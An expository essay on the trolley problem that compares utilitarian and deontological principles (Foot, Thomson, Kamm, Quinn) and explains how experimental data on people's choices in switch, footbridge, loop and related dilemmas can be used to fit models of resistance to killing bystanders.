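# Resistance to killing bystanders in the trolley problem: the ethical theories and the models fitted to people's choices

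## The trolley cases and the two kinds of theory

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. Philosophers study it through short invented emergencies in which the number of deaths at stake stays the same, usually one against five, while the way the one person dies varies. Psychologists have since put the same emergencies to very large numbers of people, so there is now data on how people answer as well as a debate about which answers are correct.

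In the *switch case*, a runaway trolley with nobody on board is rolling towards five people who cannot get off the track in time. You are standing next to a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will turn onto a side track and kill one person who is standing there. If you leave it alone, the five will die. Do you throw the switch?

In the *footbridge case*, there is no side track. You are on a footbridge over the line, between the trolley and the five, and a very large man is leaning on the railing beside you. If you push him over, the trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it before it reaches the five. You are too light to stop it yourself. If you do nothing, he will live and the five will die. Do you push him? In both this case and the previous one, the outcomes are certain, and you know nothing about the six people that distinguishes one from another.

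Most people would throw the switch, and far fewer would push the man. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases to visitors to a website and analysed 70,000 people's answers. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the switch drew more support than the push in every country. The percentages are less reliable than the ordering because the respondents were volunteers, and among the roughly 20,000 who filled in a questionnaire about themselves, three quarters were men and three quarters were younger than 32. By contrast, in *The Trolley Problem*, a law-review article that sets out both cases, Thomson (1985) reported that everybody she had asked thought it impermissible to push the man.

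On those averages, about a fifth of respondents would not turn the trolley and about half would not push. This tendency to refuse, or to rate as wrong, an intervention that kills an otherwise safe person in order to save more people is the *resistance to killing bystanders*. (The bystander in that phrase is the potential victim. Thomson, confusingly, uses the same word for the person standing at the switch.)

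### The utilitarian account

A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone affected, with each person counting equally. This view combines several claims that a person could accept or reject separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists eleven in the classic theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, and three matter for the trolley cases. First, only outcomes determine whether an act is right, so it makes no difference in itself whether someone is killed by a diverted trolley or by being pushed in front of one. Second, a stranger's life counts as much as the life of the agent's brother. Third, the goods and harms to different people can be added up, and the right act is the one with the best total.

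Not everyone accepts this adding-up. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that the numbers should not count. Thomson thought Taurek might tell the driver of a runaway trolley, who must steer into either five people or one, to flip a coin.

The founders of utilitarianism held that pleasure is the only good, and some later utilitarians prefer to count satisfied desires, but five ordinary lives outweigh one on either measure. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading because utilitarians add up gains and losses rather than counting people. A severe loss to a few people can therefore outweigh a small gain to many. In the trolley cases, both methods give the same answer because everyone stands to lose the same thing.

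For a utilitarian, the switch and the footbridge pose the same choice, because in both cases one person dies if the agent acts and five die if the agent does nothing. Utilitarianism requires the best available act, so the agent is obliged, not just permitted, to turn the trolley and to push the man.

That verdict assumes that the act has no other consequences. A utilitarian could object to pushing because people would come to fear standing near strangers on bridges. Or she could judge general rules, rather than single acts, by their outcomes and conclude that a rule against killing innocent people does the most good. So pushing is "the utilitarian answer" only under the plain version of the theory, in which the agent compares only one death with five.

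### Constraints, and how they differ from duties to help

On the most familiar deontological views, some choices are wrong however good their effects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). In *Deontological ethics* (2011), McNaughton and Rawling use the word *constraint* for a moral restriction that may require a person not to bring about the best outcome, and that does not stem from a special relationship such as parenthood. The constraint in the trolley cases is a limit on harming people who threaten nobody. The philosopher Frances Kamm calls it a side-constraint, as Lillehammer explains in the 2023 essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. Some deontologists treat constraints as absolute, while others allow people to violate them to avert a catastrophe.

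Accepting a constraint on killing is different from thinking that killings are very bad events. Someone who thought only that killings are very bad might try to minimise them, and would then kill one innocent man to stop two murders elsewhere. A deontologist who accepts the constraint would refuse, at least when the numbers are that small. Critics find it paradoxical to treat killings as so bad and yet refuse one that would prevent more of them.

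One reply is that the duty is personal. Each of us must refrain from killing, and preventing killings by other people does not exempt anyone. Some deontologists reply more radically that wrongs to different people do not add up, since nobody suffers the sum. But if wrongs do not add up across people, it is hard to see why deaths should, and if deaths do not add up, there is no reason to turn the trolley away from the five.

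A constraint also differs from a duty to help. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the paper that brought the runaway tram into the modern debate, Foot (1967) separated negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties to bring aid. Suppose a doctor has one large dose of a scarce drug. One patient needs all of it, and five others need a fifth each. Foot assumed that we would treat the five, and no constraint forbids this, because the doctor is only choosing whom to help. Now suppose the patients can survive only on a serum made from the body of a particular man, whom the doctor would have to kill. The doctor would then be injuring one person to help others, and Foot held that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. She added that even the duty to feed one's own children does not make it permissible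 to commit murder for the food.

Someone who refuses to push the man therefore kills nobody and breaks no constraint on killing, though failing to help the five may be regrettable or even wrong. A deontologist can care a great deal about the five, and give weight to their number, and still think the push is impermissible.

The same distinction explains why it matters who diverts the tram. Foot's agent was the driver, who has to injure either five people or one, so both of his duties are negative and he should do the least injury he can. Thomson replaced him with a passer-by, who would kill nobody if he did nothing. She thought that the passer-by is permitted to throw the switch, and concluded that killing one person is not always worse than letting five die. Any constraint that protects the man on the footbridge therefore has to be narrower than a ban on killing one person to save five.

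Most deontologists hold that the agent may turn the trolley but may not push the man. They disagree about why. Some appeal to what the agent intends, some to what the agent causes, and some to the use of the victim's body. On the footbridge, the agent could not save the five without the large man, whereas turning the trolley would save them just as well if nobody were on the side track.

| Act | Utilitarian account | Most deontological accounts | Average share choosing it, in the data of Awad and colleagues |
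|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the trolley onto one person | Required | Permitted | 81% |
| Pushing the man off the footbridge | Required | Forbidden | 51% |

The two accounts directly conflict only in the footbridge case. At the switch, the utilitarian account requires turning the trolley and the other only permits it, so a person who turns it could hold either view. On the utilitarian account, a person who does nothing acts wrongly, but Thomson disagreed. She also had an explanation for the discomfort that some people feel about turning the trolley. Whoever turns it gives up the life of the man on the side track to save the five, although he never volunteered it. Thomson suspected that this wrongs him, even though it is permissible.

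### What an answer reveals about the person who gives it

Psychologists sometimes name the answers after the theories. For each case, for example, *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* labelled participants "deontological" if they judged it morally unacceptable to act and "utilitarian" if they judged it acceptable. By that scoring, Thomson in 1985 was a utilitarian in the switch case and a deontologist in the bridge case, although she held a single, non-utilitarian view of both.

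The labels do not fit the switch case because most deontologists permit turning the trolley. Some forbid it, and Thomson later joined them. William FitzPatrick argues in Lillehammer's collection that she should not have changed her mind, and Kamm still thinks the turn is permissible. Even the stronger view, that the passer-by is obliged to throw the switch, can be held by non-utilitarians. Helen Frowe has defended it on the premise that people have a duty to prevent harm when they can do so without violating anyone's rights or bearing an unreasonable burden. Peter Graham rejects that premise, but anyone who holds it plainly takes rights seriously.

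A person who chooses to act, even on the footbridge, need not be a utilitarian. She might accept a constraint against killing but think that it gives way when five lives are at stake. She might weigh five strangers against one in this emergency but put her own family first everywhere else, although utilitarianism requires impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology mentions an agent at the switch who turns the trolley because he hates the man on the side track, knowing that he will also save the five. A dataset of choices would not distinguish him from someone who turned it in order to save them.

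Guy Kahane and Jim Everett make a similar criticism of the psychological research. According to Lillehammer's summary of their chapter, some of the lay answers that psychologists classify as utilitarian are only loosely related to what philosophers mean by the word. Other answers do resemble part of the theory, but the rest of the person's moral thinking does not. Refusals are also hard to interpret. Someone may refuse to push because she accepts a constraint, doubts that a human body could stop a trolley, or is reluctant to do anything at all in an emergency.

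### Three separate questions

Much of the trouble comes from confusing three questions: what is right in these cases, what people choose, and which formula predicts their choices. A utilitarian can accept every figure that Awad and colleagues report and still hold that the people who would not push are mistaken. Nor does a deontologist have reason to change position because half the visitors to a website would push. Drawing conclusions about what anyone ought to do from what people think requires a further, contested argument.

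"What people choose" also covers answers to different questions. Thomson asked whether one may act, and the study of adolescents asked whether acting was morally acceptable. Awad and colleagues showed a man in blue beside the track, asked what he *should* do, and offered two pictures to pick from, so a respondent who thought both options permissible still had to pick one. All of these answers are about hypothetical cases, not what somebody did at a real switch.

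To fit a *value function* to people's choices, a researcher writes a rule that gives each option a number based on its features, such as how many people die and whether the agent has to push somebody. The researcher assumes that people choose options with higher numbers more often, and a computer adjusts the weight on each feature until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as possible. If the fitted weight on pushing is large and negative, the researcher estimates that pushing counted strongly against an option in those answers, whatever reasons the respondents had.

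## Deciding which constraint is meant

A model with a fitted weight on pushing could reproduce people's answers to the footbridge case, but hardly anyone thinks that pushing itself makes it wrong to kill the large man, since pushing him out of the trolley's path would help him. The wrong must lie in some other feature of the killing. Comparing the footbridge with the switch cannot isolate that feature, because the cases differ in several ways at once. On the footbridge, the agent touches the victim, needs his body to stop the trolley, and moves him into danger. At the switch, the agent does none of these things and instead moves the danger towards the man on the side track.

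Philosophers have tried to separate these differences with further cases. In one of the most important, as Thomson tells it, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he refuses. Everybody Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not cut him up anyway, although killing one person would save five, as it would at the switch. A satisfactory constraint has to rule out taking the young man's organs and pushing the man off the footbridge, without also ruling out turning the trolley at the switch.

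### Killing and letting die

One candidate is Foot's distinction between the duty not to injure people and the duty to help them. For cases of one against five, Thomson breaks it into the claims that killing one person is worse than letting five die and that killing five is worse than killing one. The surgeon would kill one person to avoid letting five die, so he must not operate. The tram driver must kill either five people or one, so he should steer towards the one.

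The bystander at the switch is the obvious problem for Foot's principle, which forbids him to turn the trolley because he is in the same position as the surgeon. (Thomson had already raised this objection in 1976, with a passenger called Frank in the bystander's role.) Quinn (1989) defended a weaker principle in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, a rights-based view on which harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. On this view, saving five lives might justify turning the trolley. But the surgeon would also save five lives by killing one person, so the same reasoning would justify his killing too. Changing the strength of the principle therefore cannot separate the two cases, and the killings must differ in some other way.

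The claim that killing five is worse than killing one runs into a problem if the surgeon himself caused his patients' illness. Suppose he poisoned the five last autumn, hoping to inherit their money, and now regrets it. If he lets them die, he will have murdered five people. If he cuts up one person to save them, he will have killed one. Thomson thinks he plainly may not operate, so the number of people an agent ends up having killed cannot determine what he may do. She suggests that this depends on the alternatives open to him now. The tram driver is choosing between driving into five people and driving into one, whereas the poisoner is choosing between cutting somebody up and failing to undo what he did earlier.

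In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) argues that even Foot's principle permits drivers too much. She imagines a driver who can avoid running over the five only by pressing a button that topples a fat man off a bridge and into the trolley's path. This driver is choosing between killing five now and killing one now, so on Foot's principle he should press the button. Kamm thinks he may not. She uses a button so that the verdict can't be attributed to a dislike of close physical contact. Anyone who shares her judgement needs a restriction on how people may be killed that applies to both drivers and bystanders.

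Modellers can also go wrong by equating letting someone die with doing nothing. For Foot, to allow something in the relevant sense is to refrain from preventing a sequence of events already under way. An actor who fails to turn up usually spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled. Likewise, a tram driver who does nothing drives his tram into five people. A dataset that recorded only whether the agent acted would put him in the same category as a bystander who leaves the switch alone, although on Foot's principle only the driver kills anyone.

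### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may sometimes bring about a harm he foresees even though he may not intend that harm. As Foot defines the terms, a person intends his ends and the means he takes to them, and merely foresees whatever else he knows will follow. The doctrine does not excuse every side effect. Foot counts merchants who knowingly sold poisonous cooking oil as murderers, although nobody's death was part of their plan.

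Thomson draws a general test from the contrast between the footbridge and the switch. An agent uses someone if he could not have saved the five had that person vanished just before he acted. By this test, the surgeon uses the one person.

Foot took the doctrine seriously because people who rejected it seemed to have no good answer to certain cases. In one, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. As with the tram driver, one person would die instead of five, yet most of us are appalled by the idea. Foot pointed out that if the man on the track found a foothold at the side of the tunnel, the driver would not leap off and brain him with a crowbar. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, and would have to try something else if the hanging failed. Foot also saw that this contrast is partly about probability, since a death that the plan requires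 is nearly certain and one that it doesn't require may never happen. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) examines whether, when the probabilities are equal, there is any intrinsic moral difference between attacking someone directly and harming her as a side effect.

Foot's main objection to double effect is a case in which it permits too much. A hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. Double effect would permit this because his death, like the death at the switch, would be a side effect that is of no use to anyone. Yet making the gas seems wrong, and Foot remarked that the patient's relatives would presumably win if they sued.

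Thomson's looping track suggests that the doctrine also permits too little. In this case, the side track rejoins the main line, and the man on it is fat enough to stop the trolley, which would otherwise come back and hit the five from the other direction. The bystander therefore needs him to save the five, just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson thought that the bystander may turn the trolley anyway, because she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She reported that some people feel more discomfort about the loop than about the ordinary switch. A defender of double effect could side with them and reject her verdict, but it would be much harder to defend making the gas.

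It is also hard to say exactly what the agent's means are. Foot imagines potholers trapped in a flooding cave by a fat man who is stuck in its mouth. They dynamite him and explain afterwards that they didn't want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. The surgeon could likewise say that he wanted the organs and would have been glad if the young man had survived without them. McMahan (1994) observed in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the traditional doctrine rules out nothing if an agent's intentions are read this narrowly.

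In a companion paper with the same main title, Quinn proposed a repair. His definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, is that harmful agency is *direct* when the agent deliberately involves a victim in something because that involvement will further his purpose, and the victim is harmed at least partly as a result. The agent need not intend the harm. The surgeon's plea therefore fails, because he certainly meant to involve the young man. Quinn held that direct agency is harder to justify because the agent presumes the victim is available for his purposes.

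This deals with the dynamite case, but it seems to leave the other two unresolved. The bystander in the loop case involves his victim, while the agent in the hospital case does not. Quinn could use his view about harmful action to rule out the hospital case, but the bystander at the ordinary switch also kills by acting. McMahan criticised the repair, and Reibetanz (1998) objected to its rationale, arguing that people can do permissible things for exactly the reasons Quinn finds offensive. Kamm similarly argues that a driver may turn the trolley even if his motive is vile, as when he turns it only because his enemy is on the other track.

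### Redirecting a threat without violating a right

By 1985 Thomson had concluded that "kill" and "let die" were too blunt to solve the problem, and that she should look instead at how each agent kills and saves. She could find no independent support for the claim that the surgeon would violate the young man's right to life while the bystander would violate nobody's rights. If the main track had been empty, turning the trolley onto the man on the side track would surely have violated his right to life. Anyone who makes the claim must therefore explain why the presence of five people on the main track cancels that right when five dying patients do not cancel the young man's.

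She proposed instead that both agents infringe a right, and that two further conditions together make it permissible for the bystander to do so:

1. He saves the five by making the thing that already threatens them threaten the one person instead.
2. The steps he takes to achieve this do not themselves infringe any stringent right of that person's.

Under this "distributive exemption", the bystander may turn the trolley because it will do harm whatever he does, and he only arranges for it to harm fewer people. The exemption doesn't cover the surgeon, because organ failure threatens his patients but not the young man. It doesn't cover making the gas either, since the fumes are a new danger. But if fumes from the building next door were already drifting towards a room with five patients, Thomson thought the hospital could permissibly deflect them towards a room with one.

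The footbridge case satisfies condition 1, because the trolley would hit the large man and spare the five. It fails condition 2, because toppling someone off a footbridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt, whereas turning a trolley onto a track infringes nobody's rights if the trolley misses. Wobbling the handrail to make him fall also fails condition 2, because the wobble saves the five only by toppling him. The looping track case satisfies both conditions, so the principle gives the verdict Thomson wanted in that case.

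What the principle permits depends on which rights count as "stringent". Some people told Thomson that the bystander may trespass on the victim's land to reach the switch, or use the victim's nail file to throw it, and she was prepared to agree because these are minor property rights. Then she described a mayor who has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever run there. Thomson thought it plain that the mayor may not turn a trolley onto a patient eating lunch there, and was greatly surprised that some people disagreed. She concluded that they must think the patient's right less stringent than she did. She may be right, but any disagreement could be explained this way, so the principle predicts little until somebody ranks the rights in advance. Thomson also admitted that it wasn't clear to her why redirecting threats, and nothing else,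 should be exempt.

Kamm doubts that a rescue that kills someone must redirect an existing threat to be permissible. Suppose that five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. A bystander can swing them to safety, but their weight there will start a rockslide that kills someone. Thomson's conditions rule out the rescue because the rocks threatened nobody before, but Kamm thinks it is permissible.

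Kamm's alternative depends on whether an event causes the five to be safe or already includes their being safe. When the trolley turns away, their safety is part of that event rather than a later effect of it. If a second trolley knocks the first one off course, however, it causes their safety. Under Kamm's *Principle of Permissible Harm*, roughly, it is permissible if saving the larger number, or an event that amounts to saving them, kills fewer people. It is impermissible to save them by a mere means that itself directly kills someone, or by harming someone as such a means. So a bystander may not send in the second trolley if it will run over a man on its way, even though hitting the man isn't needed to save the five and the bystander does nothing more violent than turn a trolley. Kamm suggests that in the permissible cases one person takes another's place as the victim, while in the impermissible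 cases the agent subordinates one person to another.

She also found a counterexample to this principle. The five face a trolley and, separately, a deadly tractor. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will kill one man and press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley doesn't in itself amount to saving the five, because the tractor would still kill them if the switch weren't pressed. The principle therefore rules out turning the trolley, but Kamm thinks the bystander may do so.

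The table sets the four principles against the verdicts that Foot, Thomson (in 1985) and Kamm reached.

| Case | Verdict to match | Killing and letting die | Double effect | Redirection and rights | Permissible Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver turns the tram | may | may | may | may | may |
| Bystander turns the trolley | may | may not (fails) | may | may | may |
| Bystander turns it onto the loop | may | may not (fails) | may not (fails) | may | may |
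| Surgeon takes the organs | may not | may not | may not | may not | may not |
| Bystander pushes the man | may not | may not | may not | may not | may not |
| Hospital makes the gas | may not | may not | may (fails) | may not | may not |
| Driver topples the man by button | may not | may (fails) | may not | may not | may not |
| Bystander swings the turntable | may | may not (fails) | may | may not (fails) | may |

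The clean right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks. Kamm describes the usual method as proposing a principle, finding a case that breaks it, revising the principle and repeating the process. A principle revised to fit these cases will naturally fit them. Several of the verdicts also rest on the intuitions of one or two philosophers. A modeller explaining ordinary respondents' choices has no particular reason to prefer the most refined principle, and may find that a cruder one predicts those choices better.

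### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson reversed her earlier judgement that the bystander may turn the trolley, and held that the bystander may not. The earlier judgement had been the main difficulty for Foot's view.

Thomson's argument begins with a bystander at a switch who has three options. He can do nothing and let five people die, send the trolley to the right, where it will kill one workman, or send it to the left, where it will kill him. Thomson claims that if someone wants to do a good deed and could bear the burden of it himself, then other things being equal he may do it only if he does bear it. She concludes that the bystander may not send the trolley at the workman. She also holds that morality doesn't require him to die for five strangers, so he may leave the switch alone.

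If the left-hand track is removed, the bystander can no longer turn the trolley onto himself. Most of us would not have done that anyway, and Thomson says that someone like this cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to sacrifice another person. She thinks that even a bystander who really would have given up his own life may not turn the trolley, because the workman has not agreed to give up his and doesn't have to. The driver, in her view, must turn it, because otherwise he will kill five people unjustly.

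If this is right, the bystander may neither turn the trolley nor push the man, and Foot's principle was already correct about his case.

Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, argues that what a person can decently feel entitled to do does not settle what he may do. Someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives is in no position to feel entitled to blacken anyone else's, but he ought to do it if that is the only way to save the five. A president who dodged the draft in his youth may be a hypocrite if he introduces one, but whether he should introduce it depends on the reasons for and against a draft. An unwilling bystander could also hand the switch to somebody who would have sacrificed herself. Shaver notes that people knew all along that the workman had not consented, and most of them still thought five deaths were worse than one. If his lack of consent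 were decisive, the three-way switch would be irrelevant.

Thomson might answer that people owe one another small sacrifices, such as a toenail, but not their lives. Kamm has examples that avoid this reply. A swimmer may keep the life preserver she needs, though five others will drown without it. If she has a spare, she may throw it to the five and let a sixth person drown, which imposes on him a loss that she need not have accepted herself. Thomson could protest that the swimmer only lets him die. But then the whole argument depends on the difference between killing and letting die, and the point about imposing losses one would not accept oneself adds nothing. Kamm also thinks that someone may put a shield around the five, knowing that the trolley will glance off it and kill another person, even if she would not have done so had the shield sent the trolley towards her.

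The driver with the button is also a problem for Thomson's new position that a person must not kill five if he can kill one instead. Her position seems to imply that this driver must topple the man off the bridge. If Thomson doesn't accept that, she still has to explain why some ways of killing are worse than others.

Thomson's argument therefore looks weak, but her conclusion might still be right. Kamm believes the strongest argument for it is one Thomson did not give. A trolley is heading for eight people. The bystander can turn it left, where it will kill one person, or right, where it will block the path he needs to rescue five others whom nobody else can reach. Kamm thinks he should turn it right, letting five die rather than killing one. She then has to explain why he may kill one to save five at the ordinary switch. Her tentative answer is that people in the path of a trolley have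 a complaint about being hit, whereas people who lose help that the bystander was free to withhold do not. Anyone unpersuaded by that answer has a respectable reason to leave the switch alone, so a modeller should not treat the roughly one in five respondents who would not turn the trolley as mere noise.

### The utilitarian answers

A utilitarian can avoid these difficulties by accepting the push. The plain version of the theory implies that every agent in the table should act, so the only thing left to explain is why so many people think otherwise. Joshua Greene, for example, tries to trace their judgements to emotional reactions. But accepting the push also means accepting the surgeon's operation, the gas and the framing of the innocent man. Foot worries too that a mad murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill one innocent person just by threatening to kill two.

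The utilitarian can reasonably say that giving in to threats would invite more of them, and that people would soon stop visiting hospitals that killed healthy visitors. These are good reasons against such policies in real life, but they no longer apply if the example specifies that nobody will find out. She then has to say that the surgeon should operate. Her position is consistent, and opponents cannot refute it by repeating the intuition she rejects. But anyone who is more certain that the surgeon should not operate than that utilitarianism is true has a reason to give up the theory.

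Other utilitarians would defend the refusal by judging general rules instead of single acts, a view known as *rule utilitarianism*. The standard objection is that people would then have to follow the best rule even when breaking it would obviously do more good. In the trolley problem, they would have to let four more people die for the sake of a rule whose only purpose is to promote well-being.

The philosopher R. M. Hare tried to avoid this with a *two-level* theory. People follow simple, general principles that they can learn and remember at the intuitive level, and work out which action has the best consequences at the critical level. Hare illustrated the levels with an imaginary "archangel", who has superhuman knowledge and no weaknesses and so needs no principles, and a "prole", who cannot think critically and has to rely on them. Real people are a bit of both. On this account, a strong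 reluctance to kill is good because people who calculated afresh in every emergency would make terrible mistakes.

This plausibly explains why a utilitarian should be glad that people resist pushing, but it is less successful as a defence of the refusal itself. Hare says that critical thinking is necessary when everyday principles conflict, and when something highly unusual about a case makes one doubt that they fit it. Both conditions hold in the footbridge case. An agent who thought critically and believed the stipulated facts would conclude that she should push, unless she distrusted her own judgement in the heat of the moment. David McNaughton has objected that nobody can keep the two kinds of thinking separate. Hare replied that he did his own moral thinking this way, which shows at most that it is possible.

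A modeller can't learn from either theory what the rule is. "Do not kill", "do not use people" and "do not attack people" would all do some good, but they give different verdicts on the switch or the loop. Hare, though, requires that the principles be easy to learn. If ordinary resistance comes from principles of that sort, one would expect it to depend on crude features such as physical violence, and not on the finer point of whether a rescue causes someone's safety or amounts to it.

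### What a dataset would have to record

Each of these principles depends on facts that a list of casualties leaves out:

- **Killing and letting die:** whether the agent would be killing people or letting them die under each option, including the option of doing nothing. This requires the agent's role, such as driver or passer-by, as well as whether the agent moves.
- **Double effect:** whether the rescue would still work if the victim were not there. Quinn's version requires a record of whether the plan involves the victim at all.
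- **Redirection and rights:** whether the thing that would kill the one person was already threatening the others, and what the agent does to that person along the way, including any push, trespass or broken promise. Someone has to rank those rights before looking at the answers.
- **Permissible Harm:** whether the rescue itself kills the victim or a tool for bringing it about does, and, if the plan needs the victim to be hit, whether the hit stops a danger that the rescue created or one that existed already.
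- **Thomson's 2008 view:** the agent's role again, whether the agent could have taken the harm instead, and whether the victim consented.
- **Utilitarianism:** on the plain version, only the number of deaths under each option. For the rule-based versions, the modeller also has to write down a rule and record which options break it.

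## Choosing dilemmas that reveal the resistance

A researcher could record all of these facts about every dilemma and still be unable to tell the principles apart. If the agent pushes the victim in every dilemma where the plan depends on using him, no number of answers would show whether respondents object to using people or to pushing them.

The standard remedy is to write two versions of a dilemma with the same number of deaths under each option but one other difference. Someone who cares only about how many people die will answer both versions alike. If 80% of respondents accept the killing in one version and 60% accept it in the other, that difference accounts for 20 percentage points of resistance. The subtraction also removes anything that affects answers to both versions equally, such as a dislike of puzzles about death.

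The plain comparison between the switch and the footbridge breaks this rule. Acceptance was 30 points lower for the footbridge in the 42-country data, but that gap reflects the push, the need for the victim's body, his move into danger and some less obvious differences. The man on the side track, unlike the man on the bridge, is already standing where trolleys run. Only the footbridge case requires respondents to believe that a human body will stop a trolley. The footbridge text that Awad and colleagues used also mentions that the agent is too light to stop the boxcar himself, which may make respondents think of self-sacrifice.

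The same respondents also answered Thomson's looping track case, in which the trolley would loop back and hit the five if the one person's body did not stop it. On average, 72% sided with Thomson and chose to turn the trolley. Acceptance drops by 9 points from the ordinary switch case to the loop, where the plan needs the victim's body, and by another 21 points when the agent has to push him. The 21-point drop is still hard to interpret because pushing the man adds physical force and also puts him in the trolley's path.

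### Action, intention and force

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles using pairs of stories that differed in one feature. In some pairs, the agent caused harm by acting in one story and by failing to act in the other. In others, the harm was a means in one story and a side effect in the other, or the agent touched the victim in only one. Visitors to a website rated the harmful choices on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. They tended to rate harm as worse when the agent acted, when the harm was a means and when there was physical contact.

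The researchers then asked people to justify the differences between their own ratings. Most could explain why they had treated an action differently from an omission, but only about a third could explain why they had treated harm used as a means differently from harm caused as a side effect. A modeller therefore cannot learn which constraint people follow just by asking them, because people don't mention some of the features that change their answers.

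A badly chosen dilemma can hide even the difference between action and omission. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews an experiment in which 293 people faced a simulated trolley. Some had to act to save the larger number, and others had to refrain from acting. The larger number survived in 90% of the first group's choices and 88% of the second group's. When people choose to act this often, there is hardly any resistance left to detect, so the similar percentages don't show that nobody minds acting.

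A case in which intervening saves no extra lives avoids this ceiling. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes an "Equal Switch" scenario, in which a trolley is about to kill one workman and John can send it towards a different workman instead. The two options are equally good on the plain utilitarian account, so John may do either. This scenario drew less agreement than any of the other four in the study. Respondents who call the switch unacceptable must be objecting to the intervention itself, though their objection could be a moral one about killing or simply a dislike of interfering.

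*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser and colleagues, 2007) contains the best-matched pair of dilemmas for comparing harm as a means with harm as a side effect. Several thousand people judged online whether an agent's action was permissible, and 85% accepted the switch while only 12% accepted the footbridge. The matched pair used a looping track. In the first case, a heavy man on the loop would stop the trolley. In the second, a heavy object would stop it, and a man happened to be standing in front of the object. The agent does the same thing in both cases and the same people live and die, but the plan depends on hitting the man only in the first. Acceptance was 56% in the first case and 72% in the second.

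This 16-point difference is better evidence for an effect of intention than the 73-point difference between the switch and the footbridge. It is also good evidence that the effect by itself is too small to explain the 73-point difference.

*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene et al., 2009) found a large part of the remainder. It defined *personal force* as force that comes from the agent's muscles and acts directly on the victim. A shove with a pole involves personal force without touch, and a switch that opens a trapdoor under the victim involves neither. The paper also includes a case in which the agent must run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man off on the way. The switch sends the trolley down an empty track, so knocking him off does not help the rescue.

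| How the one person dies | Does the plan need him? | Personal force? | Share accepting it, in Greene and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes him with bare hands | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| The agent pushes him with a pole | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| The agent opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | Yes | No | 59% |
| The agent opens the trapdoor from far away | Yes | No | 63% |
| The agent turns the trolley onto the loop | Yes | No | 81% |
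| The agent knocks him off while running to a switch | No | Yes | 81% |

Acceptance differs by only two points between pushing with hands and pushing with a pole, and distance from the victim also makes little difference. Replacing the push with a trapdoor raises acceptance by about 28 points. So squeamishness about touching or being near the victim doesn't fully explain why people refuse to push. Yet the runner also uses his own muscles to knock a man to his death, and four fifths of respondents accepted that. Greene and colleagues concluded that force and intention interact, so that force matters a great deal when the victim is used as a means and very little when he isn't. A model that subtracts one fixed amount for force and another for using someone cannot reproduce this pattern without a further term for the combination.

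Even that model would be incomplete. The loop and the trapdoor both use the victim without personal force, so a model with only those two features has to predict the same answer for both, but the answers differ by about 20 points. The missing feature may be Thomson's distinction between redirecting a threat and exposing someone to it, since the loop sends the trolley to the man and the trapdoor drops the man in front of the trolley. The gap may also arise because a trapdoor in a footbridge is strange to imagine.

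A single percentage, such as the share of people who refuse to push, is an unreliable measure of the resistance. This share was 88% for Hauser and colleagues and 49% for Awad and colleagues. The first team asked what was permissible and the second asked what the man in blue should do, and they recruited different people more than a decade apart. Awad and colleagues note that acceptance of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, to about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990, and that most of their respondents were young. The difference between switch and footbridge was in the same direction in both studies, but it shrank from 73 points to 30, so a weight fitted to one sample may be badly wrong for another.

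### What holds across cultures

Most early experiments used Western respondents. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene's design in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Each of their 27,502 participants judged one trolley dilemma and one speedboat dilemma with the same structure, in which people are drowning instead of standing on tracks. Participants rated how acceptable the killing was from 1 to 9.

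The researchers decided in advance to exclude people who were confused, inattentive or already familiar with such dilemmas, which removed 81% of the sample. More than half of all participants were familiar with them, which suggests that people new to trolley problems are now hard to find.

The first experiment varied only personal force. In the trolley version, personal force lowered acceptability by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. The speedboat version gave similar results. The conclusion was the same when the analysis included people who already knew the dilemmas, and when it included everybody. This is the most secure finding about force, although Bago and colleagues call the effect universal only for the cultures they tested, because the participants were mostly young, educated people with internet access.

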